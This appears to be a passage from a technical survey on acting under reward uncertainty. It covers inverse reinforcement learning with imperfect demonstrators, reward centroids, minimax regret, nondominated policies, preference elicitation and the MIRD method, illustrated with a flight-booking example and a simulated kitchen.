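When no further environments are available, an agent can choose a single reward from the feasible set and plan with it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* does this for its imperfect demonstrators. The feasible set contains the rewards under which each demonstrator's regret stays within a declared limit. The rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale. The chosen reward maximises the demonstrators' average lead over a deliberately poor baseline policy, which excludes constant rewards because all policies tie under them.

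One experiment used 20 × 20 grids with 20 hidden shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew only one shortcut and contributed 100 runs. The researchers measured the regret of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps. This regret fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A standard method that fits a single reward to all the data barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. When each new demonstrator instead knew one more shortcut than the last, regret fell from 0.428 to 0.002, compared with 0.594 to 0.330 for the standard method.

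A constant reward would score a perfect zero on this measure, so a low score shows that the learned reward permits the right behaviour, but not that it rules out the wrong behaviour. Another experiment gives better evidence on that point. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to score their answers. With all five demonstrators, it scored a correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 75.2% of the time. The standard method averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing.

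The paper's guarantees apply only to the training environment. The main one bounds the truly optimal policy's regret under every reward in the feasible set. The bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators has a small declared regret and visits states and actions almost as often as the optimal policy does.

The flight example shows how the choice can go wrong there. Suppose the observer has seen Alice book B and uses a random choice among the four flights as the baseline. B's lead over the baseline is 3.25p − 0.75, which is largest at the top of the feasible range, p = 0.8. A and B tie at that weight, even with H on sale, so an agent that plans with p = 0.8 might book either. If Alice's true weight is 0.5, B is worse for her than H by 0.5, and A is worse by 2. A linear objective tends to select such extreme rewards. The paper also proposes an optional penalty that keeps untried actions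 strictly worse than demonstrated ones, which pushes the choice towards the interior of the feasible range.

### Averaging over the feasible set

An agent can instead minimise its average regret over the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, observe that this requires solving only one ordinary decision problem. Only the second term of the regret, V*(w) − w·μ(π), depends on π, so the best policy is the one that is optimal for the average reward, or centroid. If p is equally likely to be anywhere from 3/7 to 0.8, its average is about 0.614. At that weight, with H on sale, H costs 3 and B costs 3.16, so the agent books H.

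The answer depends on whether "equally likely" applies to the weight on each hour or the weight on each dollar, and neither scale is more natural than the other. If the observer fixes the weight on each hour at 1 and lets the weight on each dollar vary, the same feasible range runs from 0.75 to 4, with an average of 2.375. At that average, B's weighted total is 9.75 and H's is 10.125, so the agent books B, which has the lower total.

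Lazzati and Metelli identify a related problem with the common practice of treating every reward in a cube as equally likely. It makes some policies more likely than others to be optimal. Similarly, if p is uniform between 0 and 1, B is the best of the four original flights about twice as often as C. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the optimal values and how far each action can fall short of the best one. They choose the limits so that every deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal in the training environment, but this may not hold in a different environment.

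With this choice, the centroids have simple formulas. For an optimal expert with a deterministic policy, the rescaled average reward is 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visits and 0 for the other actions there. The algorithm assigns every action in an unvisited state a value of 1 divided by the number of actions. For an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, the average reward is log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes action a in state s.

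An agent can estimate these centroids from recordings alone, without knowing the transition probabilities. If an optimal expert visits 20 states, each with at least a 10% chance per run, 60 runs are enough to find the centroid exactly with a 95% chance. Each run must have at least as many steps as the environment has states.

If the model of the expert is right, planning with the centroid in the training environment gives a policy that is optimal for the expert's true reward. This guarantee doesn't extend to new environments, as the randomising expert shows. By the earlier formula linking a reward to the policy trained on it with a penalty, this expert's centroid is the true reward plus a shaping term, divided by the strength of the bonus. The shaping term contains an average over next states under the old transition probabilities, so it need not cancel under new ones, as in the example of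 the two roads. Lazzati and Metelli show that in any new environment with the same states and actions, an error of ε in the centroid changes the best achievable return by at most ε/(1 − γ). This bound applies to returns under the centroid, not under the expert's true reward.

Their simulations used a 10 × 10 grid in which the four movement actions reverse direction in the new environment, so that "left" moves the agent right. Agents that planned with the centroid tended to return to the states the expert had visited and repeat the expert's actions there, much like an agent designed to copy the expert's visit frequencies as closely as possible. Repeating the actions is reasonable if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but it could be a mistake under reversed controls if the expert cared about where they led. The researchers report no regret figures that would show how much reward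 this loses.

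## How to act when no single policy is optimal throughout

Suppose Alice's assistant must book one of the original four flights, and her weight on price could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Flight D is best at one end of the range and flight A at the other, so every booking risks some loss. The table compares the four flights, and a random choice between two of them, at both ends of the range.

| Choice | Cost at p = 0.1 | Cost at p = 0.9 | Average cost | Highest cost | Largest regret |
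|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.2 | 1.8 | 5 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| B | 4.7 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| C | 2.4 | 5.6 | 4 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| D | 1.8 | 8.2 | 5 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| B with probability 4/7, otherwise C | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.71 | 1.91 |

B has the lowest average cost, but the random choice does better in the last two columns. Which one the assistant should book depends on what it believes about p and on which kind of loss matters most.

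### Maximising expected return

An agent may have a belief about the weights, meaning a probability for each weight vector in W. If w̄ is the mean of the weights under this belief, the expected return of a policy is

E[w·μ(π)] = E[w]·μ(π) = w̄·μ(π).

An agent that will learn nothing more before it acts should therefore choose a policy that is optimal at the mean weights. If p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 are equally likely, the mean is 0.5, so the assistant should book B at an expected cost of 3.5. This rule requires solving only one ordinary decision problem, and it accounts for which weights are more plausible.

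However, the mean depends on how the corners are scaled. Multiplying the weights at a corner by a positive number doesn't change which flight is best there, but it does change that corner's influence on the mean. If we multiply the weights at p = 0.1 by 1.5, the mean weights correspond to p = 0.42, and C is best. Multiplying them by 5 makes D best, and multiplying the weights at p = 0.9 by 8 instead makes A best. Any of the four flights can therefore maximise expected return under an equal belief, and we can't determine the right scale from the order of the flights at each corner.

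One remedy is to scale the corners so that the best and worst options differ by the same amount at each. The weights in the table already do this, with costs running from 1.8 to 8.2 at both corners. But the scale then depends on options that nobody would take. Adding a $1 journey that lasts 60 hours would greatly widen the range of costs at p = 0.1, so rescaling would reduce that corner's influence and make A the best choice instead of B.

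### What learning the weights is worth

If the agent learns w before acting, its expected return is E[V*(w)]. Otherwise, the most it can expect is V*(w̄). The value of learning the weights is the difference:

E[V*(w)] − V*(w̄).

If the agent believes that the true weights are at one of the corners, the value of learning them is the mean of the corner optima minus the optimal value at the mean weights w̄. This difference is the gap in the test at a single weighting. Under any belief, the value of learning the weights equals the expected regret of a policy that is optimal at w̄. Learning the weights therefore has no value exactly when one policy is optimal for all the weights the agent believes possible.

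If p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, learning it reduces the expected cost from 3.5 to 1.8, which is the gap of 1.7 found earlier. If p is instead equally likely to be anywhere between those values, the expected cost with full knowledge is about 2.94, so learning p reduces the expected cost by only 0.56.

The assistant can get most of this value by asking only whether Alice prefers B or C. If she prefers C, p is below 3/7, and C is the best choice at the mean of the remaining range. If she prefers B, p is above 3/7, and B is the best choice. The expected cost falls to 3.03, so the question is worth 0.47.

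### Minimising the largest regret

An agent with no reliable belief about the weights can choose the policy whose largest regret over W is smallest. A fixed policy's regret is convex in w, so it is largest at a corner. The agent therefore needs only the optimal values at the corners and the linear program that allowed for rounding errors in the test at the corners. That program finds the smallest t for which some policy's regret is at most t at every corner. For the flights, let x(A), x(B), x(C) and x(D) be the probabilities of booking each one. The two constraints are

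6.4x(A) + 2.9x(B) + 0.6x(C) ≤ t at p = 0.1,
0.5x(B) + 3.8x(C) + 6.4x(D) ≤ t at p = 0.9.

With x(B) = 4/7 and x(C) = 3/7, both left sides are about 1.91. No choice does better, because adding 33/56 of the first constraint to 23/56 of the second gives x(B) and x(C) coefficients of 1.91, and x(A) and x(D) larger ones. Since the probabilities sum to 1, t must be at least 1.91.

The multipliers 33/56 and 23/56 can also be read as a belief about the corners. Under that belief, the mean of p is 3/7, where B and C tie, and learning p is worth 1.91, which equals the smallest achievable maximum regret. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the smallest achievable maximum regret always equals the largest value that learning the weights could have under any belief about the corners.

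Randomising reduces the largest expected regret from 2.9 to 1.91, but 1.91 is an average over the two possible bookings. If the assistant picks C and Alice's true weight is 0.9, she loses 3.8, more than she could ever lose with B. The average is more relevant if she makes many similar trips than if she makes one.

Minimising the largest regret also makes the choice between two flights depend on whether a third is available. Suppose p ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 and the assistant can't randomise. B's largest regret is 2.9 and C's is 2.6, so the assistant books C. If D then sells out, C becomes the best flight at p = 0.1, and B's largest regret falls to 2.3. The assistant now books B instead, even though it would not have booked D. The rule is sensitive to how the weights at each corner are scaled, because multiplying the weights at a corner multiplies every regret there.

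### Maximising the worst-case return

A more cautious agent can choose the policy whose lowest return over W is highest. This makes sense when the return must not fall below some level, as with the balance of an account that can't be overdrawn. For p from 0.1 to 0.8, the highest possible cost is 4.7 with B and 5.2 with C, so the assistant books B. It would book C if it minimised the largest regret instead.

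Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, object that this rule produces conservative policies. A loss that the agent can't affect can also determine which policy the rule picks. Suppose all four flights leave from the same crowded terminal, which adds 10 to Alice's cost at p = 0.1 and nothing at p = 0.9. Every flight then has its highest cost at p = 0.1, so the assistant books D, even though D is the worst flight at p = 0.9. The terminal doesn't change regret, because at any given p it adds the same amount to every flight's cost.

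The worst-case rule is easier to compute for large weight sets. A fixed policy's return is linear in w, so a linear program can find its lowest return over a set defined by linear inequalities. Replacing that program with its dual turns the search for the policy with the highest worst-case return into a single linear program, without listing the set's corners.

### Regret over large weight sets

Minimising the largest regret is much harder when inequalities define the set. Regan and Boutilier cite a 2009 proof by Xu and Mannor that the problem is NP-hard. It is difficult because the largest regret could be at any corner, and there may be far too many corners to check. If every state is a possible start, the test at an interior point still efficiently determines whether the smallest maximum regret is zero, but finding its size when it isn't zero is hard.

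Regan and Boutilier approach the problem through "nondominated" policies, which is their name for policies that are optimal somewhere in the weight set. For any policy the agent might choose, the rival that beats it by the most is always nondominated. Once these rivals are known, the method works as follows:

1. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret against a short list of challenges. Each challenge is a weight vector paired with a rival policy.
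2. For each nondominated rival, use a small linear program to find the weights at which it beats the current policy by the most.
3. Add the most damaging pair to the list and return to step 1. Stop when no pair causes more regret than the list already does.

Suppose the list of challenges starts with only D at p = 0.1, so the assistant chooses D. A beats D by 6.4 at p = 0.9, so A at p = 0.9 is added to the list. The assistant then chooses B with probability 4/7 and C with probability 3/7. No rival beats this choice by more than 1.91, so the search ends.

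Finding the nondominated policies takes far longer than using them. Regan and Boutilier generated random problems with 64 states, where six yes-or-no attributes described each state. The reward depended on one to four of these attributes, each with one uncertain value for "yes" and another for "no". The table gives averages over 20 problems of each kind.

| Attributes that affect the reward | Uncertain values | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
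|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states mattered much less. With two relevant attributes, the average number of nondominated policies rose only from 3.5 to 11.3 as the number of states grew from 4 to 64.

A single regret calculation doesn't require finding all 6,116 policies. Regret is largest at a corner, so the only rivals that matter are the policies that are optimal at corners. Eight intervals form a box with 256 corners, so solving 256 decision problems and one linear program would give the exact answer. The full list is more useful when the agent has to recalculate regret after each of a person's answers, because the corners move but the policies can be reused. It also helps when there are too many corners to list. In another test, each of up to 35 state-action pairs had its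 own uncertain reward, which gives as many as 34 billion corners.

A partial list of policies is often enough. Suppose that for every weight vector in W, some policy on the list is within ε of optimal. Regan and Boutilier prove that the maximum regret of the policy chosen with this list is within 2ε of the smallest possible, but the bound can be tightened to ε. This is because omitting policies from the list understates the chosen policy's maximum regret by at most ε, and can only lower the smallest maximum regret that the program finds. In tests with 256 states and six uncertain values, the error in the computed regret fell below 2% after about 500 policies. Finding those policies took under two hours, and each regret calculation took less than 0.4 seconds.

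Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, find the policies faster by crossing from one optimality region to the next. The running time grows in proportion to the number of policies. Problems with 64 states and a four-dimensional reward had about 10,700 nondominated policies on average. An approximate version took 26 seconds to bring the error in regret below 5%, compared with 243 seconds for Regan and Boutilier's algorithm. But it collected about 730 policies, while the slower algorithm needed only 72 because it prioritizes policies likely to bring the largest improvement.

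In *A Geometric Approach to Find Nondominated Policies to Imprecise Reward MDPs*, da Silva and Costa also judged that a few policies were enough for a decision close to the minimum, based on tests with 50 states and five or ten features. However, they estimated the true minimum from the policies that the competing algorithms had found, so a useful policy that every algorithm missed would not count as an error.

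### Asking about the weights

An agent that can ask questions can stop once the smallest maximum regret over the remaining weights is acceptable, even if it hasn't learned the weights exactly. That regret is zero once the remaining weights have a common optimal policy. For example, if Alice's answers show that p is between 0.45 and 0.75, the assistant can book B without asking anything else.

Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, use regret to choose the questions as well. Each question asks whether the reward for some action in some state is at least the midpoint of its possible range. The method multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often the current policy collects that reward, then picks the reward with the largest product, so it avoids asking about states that the policy rarely reaches.

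They tested this on a model of a system that guides a person with dementia through a 14-step task such as washing hands. At each point, the system can wait, give a more or less intrusive prompt, or call a caregiver. The designer must balance progress and independence against delay, and the reward has 12 uncertain dimensions. To keep each regret calculation within a second, they stored fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies. In one version, they used the ten seconds allowed for each answer to discard policies that were no longer optimal anywhere and add new ones.

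With these updates, the guaranteed limit on regret fell to 20% of its initial level after about 12 questions and to zero after about 60. With a fixed list, the limit took almost 35 questions to reach 20% and stopped falling at about 18%. The paper reports no trial with real caregivers, who might find it hard to say whether the cost of one prompt is at least a given number.

Comparing policies may be easier than judging numbers. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, assume that a person has fixed but unknown non-negative weights on k objectives. Shown two policies, the person names the better one if their values differ by more than ε, and otherwise calls them indistinguishable. The method has three stages:

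1. Find the policy that maximises each objective, and ask the person to compare these policies. The winner becomes the benchmark.
2. Find further policies until their feature expectations span those of every policy. This stage requires no questions.
3. Estimate the value of each of these policies as a multiple of the benchmark's value, and solve the resulting linear equations for the weights.

We can find these ratios from comparisons if doing nothing is always possible and has a value of zero. For example, if a person is indifferent between policy 2 and a gamble with a 40% chance of the benchmark and a 60% chance of doing nothing, policy 2 is worth 0.4 times as much as the benchmark. We can find this figure quickly by repeatedly halving the range of possible ratios. The total number of questions is quasilinear in k, so it grows only slightly faster than k.

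A person can't easily read a policy that lists an action for every state, so Shao and colleagues replace each policy with at most k + 1 possible runs, weighted so that their average features match the policy's. In one of their examples, driving to the airport takes 40 minutes with probability 90% and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. The drive takes 54 minutes on average, so a person with linear preferences about travel time would choose it. Someone afraid of missing a flight might choose the subway, and the method would then infer the wrong weights from that cautious choice.

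### Permitting several actions

A designer can leave some choices to the person or machine that carries out the plan instead of choosing one policy. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (Chen, Boggess and colleagues, 2021) shows how to compute a "multi-strategy", which permits one or more actions in each state. The weights on the objectives lie in intervals and sum to 1. A multi-strategy is sound if every policy that follows it keeps the expected total of each objective between a lower and an upper bound. The method looks for the sound multi-strategy that forbids the fewest actions.

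In one example, a rescue robot must balance distance against the risk of passing through fire. The policies at the corners of the weight set give bounds of 6.66 to 8.89 for distance and 0 to 1.12 for risk. The resulting multi-strategy permits two routes, so the robot has an alternative if fire blocks one. The method solved a drone problem with 113,901 states in 44 seconds when the weights were very uncertain, and permitted more than one action in 5,996 states. With narrower weight intervals, it permitted a choice in only one state. It found no solution within an hour for a team-formation problem with only 12,475 states.

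Soundness is a weak guarantee because it limits each objective separately. For p from 0.1 to 0.9, flights A and D set bounds of $1 to $9 and 1 to 9 hours. A flight that cost $9 and took 9 hours would satisfy both, so the most permissive multi-strategy would allow it, although it is worse than B for every weight in the range. With three or more objectives, the bounds can also be too narrow. Chen and colleagues calculate them only from policies that are optimal at the corners, but a policy optimal between the corners can have a total outside the range of those policies' totals. This happens in the three-way choice from Krasheninnikov and colleagues.

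In a study with 100 online participants, people preferred plans based on their stated preferences to arbitrary plans 63% of the time. They judged multi-strategies more informative than single plans 71% of the time and more satisfying 56% of the time, but showed no significant preference when asked which they liked better overall.

### Keeping options open

Sometimes an agent must act before it can ask, but expects to learn more later. In the two-state problem, Alice could take B directly or take E to the hub and then choose between F and G. Suppose again that p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 are equally likely. If the assistant must fix the whole route now, B has the lowest expected cost, 3.5, compared with 4 for E then F and 5 for E then G. But if the assistant will learn p before Alice leaves the hub, it can choose F when p = 0.1, for a total cost of 3.2, and G when p = 0.9, for 2.6. The expected cost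 of going to the hub is then 2.9, so E is the better first step.

Calculating this value exactly requires planning for everything the agent might learn. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found existing methods for this too expensive and instead adapted a method called attainable utility preservation. In each state, their agent chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − λ E[max(Qᵣ(s, ∅) − Qᵣ(s, a), 0)].

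Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and acting optimally afterwards. Qᵣ is the same value under one possible reward r, and ∅ means doing nothing for a step. The expectation is over the agent's belief about r, so the penalty is the attainable reward that the action would destroy on average. The original method builds the penalty into the reward, which discourages any plan with large effects. This version applies the penalty only when the agent selects each action, so the agent can begin such a plan and pause before an irreversible step.

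The penalty depends on which rewards the agent considers possible. The agent has no reason to preserve its ability to pursue a reward that its belief leaves out.

### Mixing behaviours instead of weights

When two sources give conflicting rewards, multiplying the likelihoods, as in ordinary Bayesian updating, works badly, because every reward is very unlikely according to one source or the other. Mixing the two weight vectors avoids that problem, but it ignores what the resulting rewards would make the agent do. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method that mixes behaviours instead, called Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD). It builds on inverse reward design, which treats a stated reward as evidence about the true one. Each possible reward is generated in three steps:

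1. Draw a number b between 0 and 1 at random.
2. Simulate a collection of runs. Each run comes from an agent that pursues the first reward with probability b, and otherwise from one that pursues the second. Both agents are noisy, meaning that they usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward under which an equally noisy agent would have the same average features as the whole collection.

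By Theorem 1, pursuing any reward generated this way gives feature expectations on the segment between F₁ and F₂, the feature expectations of the two original agents. The average features of the collection are bF₁ + (1 − b)F₂, and the third step matches that average. The proof assumes that the simulated runs are perfectly representative, so the result is only approximate when there are few runs.

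Therefore, if both agents use the same amount of soap, so does an agent that pursues any of the generated rewards. Mixing weights doesn't guarantee this. By Theorem 2, none of these agents does worse than both original agents under the true reward, because the return is linear along the segment and so is lowest at one end. In the three-way choice, suppose that only the third feature matters. Both original agents earn 1, and so does any mixture of their behaviour, but an agent that averages the weights chooses the third option and earns 0.

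The flights show a drawback of this guarantee. If Alice's true weight is 0.5, an even mixture of A and D gives her an average weighted total of 5, which is worse than B's 3.5. MIRD excludes B because neither source alone would lead to it. MIRD can also produce a strange reward. If the agents' choice probabilities are proportional to e raised to the return, with Alice's original weights of 1 and 9, the reward inferred from an even mixture is about +2.3 for each dollar and +2.3 for each hour. This reward fits the behaviour because price and hours add to 10 for both A and D, but only to 7 for B and 8 for C. In a new market, an agent with this reward would look for flights that were both slow and expensive. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a belief meant for a new environment must include the true reward, not just one that leads to the same behaviour in the old environment.

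They compare seven methods on four desirable properties:

- **Agreement:** the possible rewards preserve behaviour on which the sources agree. In the strong form, this applies to each feature separately. In the medium form, it applies only if the sources lead to the same totals for every feature. In the weak form, every combination that takes each weight from one source or the other must also lead to those totals.
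- **Independent errors:** the belief includes all of those combinations, in case each source is wrong about different features.
- **Trade-offs:** the belief includes every rate of exchange between features that lies between the two sources' rates.
- **Balance:** the behaviour that each source favours is about equally likely.

| Method | Agreement | Independent errors | Trade-offs | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
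| Add the two rewards | Medium | No | No | No |
| Normal distribution around their average | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mix the two weight vectors | Medium | No | No | Roughly |
| Mix all the combinations | Weak | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| Choose one combination at random | Weak | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRD | Strong | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The variant MIRD-IF simulates agents for all the combinations instead of just the two original rewards. For the flights, this adds weights of (−1, −1) and (−9, −9), which both favour B. No method both has strong agreement and allows for independent errors, because one of the combinations may lead to behaviour that neither source would produce, and a belief that includes it can't preserve everything on which the sources agree.

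### Tests in a simulated kitchen

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods in the grid world where a robot cooks with flour and dough and cannot undo any cooking step. The robot used the option-preserving rule above, usually with λ = 1, and the researchers repeated each test with five random seeds.

In one test, one source favoured cake, the other favoured toast, and both gave pasta a smaller weight, all with the same weights as before. Under the four methods that allow for independent errors, the robot left the flour alone because the true reward might favour pasta. Under MIRD and the method that mixes the two weight vectors, it made dough and kept both cake and toast possible. When the rewards were added, the robot had a single goal, so it went on to make cake or toast.

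The researchers count leaving the flour as a success when assessing protection against independent errors, but as a failure when assessing strong agreement. The experiment can't show which is right. Waiting wastes time if the sources' agreement on cake or toast over pasta is good evidence, but making dough destroys the only chance of pasta if each source has overrated its favourite food.

A second test was less ambiguous. A designer rewarded cake, and the other source gave cake a small positive reward because someone had already made one. Every method except the normal distribution led the robot to make another cake. Under the normal distribution, the weight on cake had a mean of about 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, which left a 22% probability that the weight was negative. The robot therefore didn't make another cake, although both sources favoured it.

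The last test examined balance. One source gave toast a weight of 1, and the other gave cake a weight between 0.01 and 0.7. λ ranged from 0.01 to 5. The desired behavior was to make dough and then stop, since dough is useful for both foods. Adding the rewards always led the robot to make toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to result in toast, but sometimes the robot did nothing because the inferred rewards could include a penalty for dough.

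MIRD did better than MIRD-IF here. Of the four combinations of weights, two favour toast, one favours cake and one favours neither, so allowing for independent errors shifted MIRD-IF's belief towards toast. Both methods would need a lot of computation in a larger environment, because every reward they generate requires a separate run of inverse reinforcement learning.
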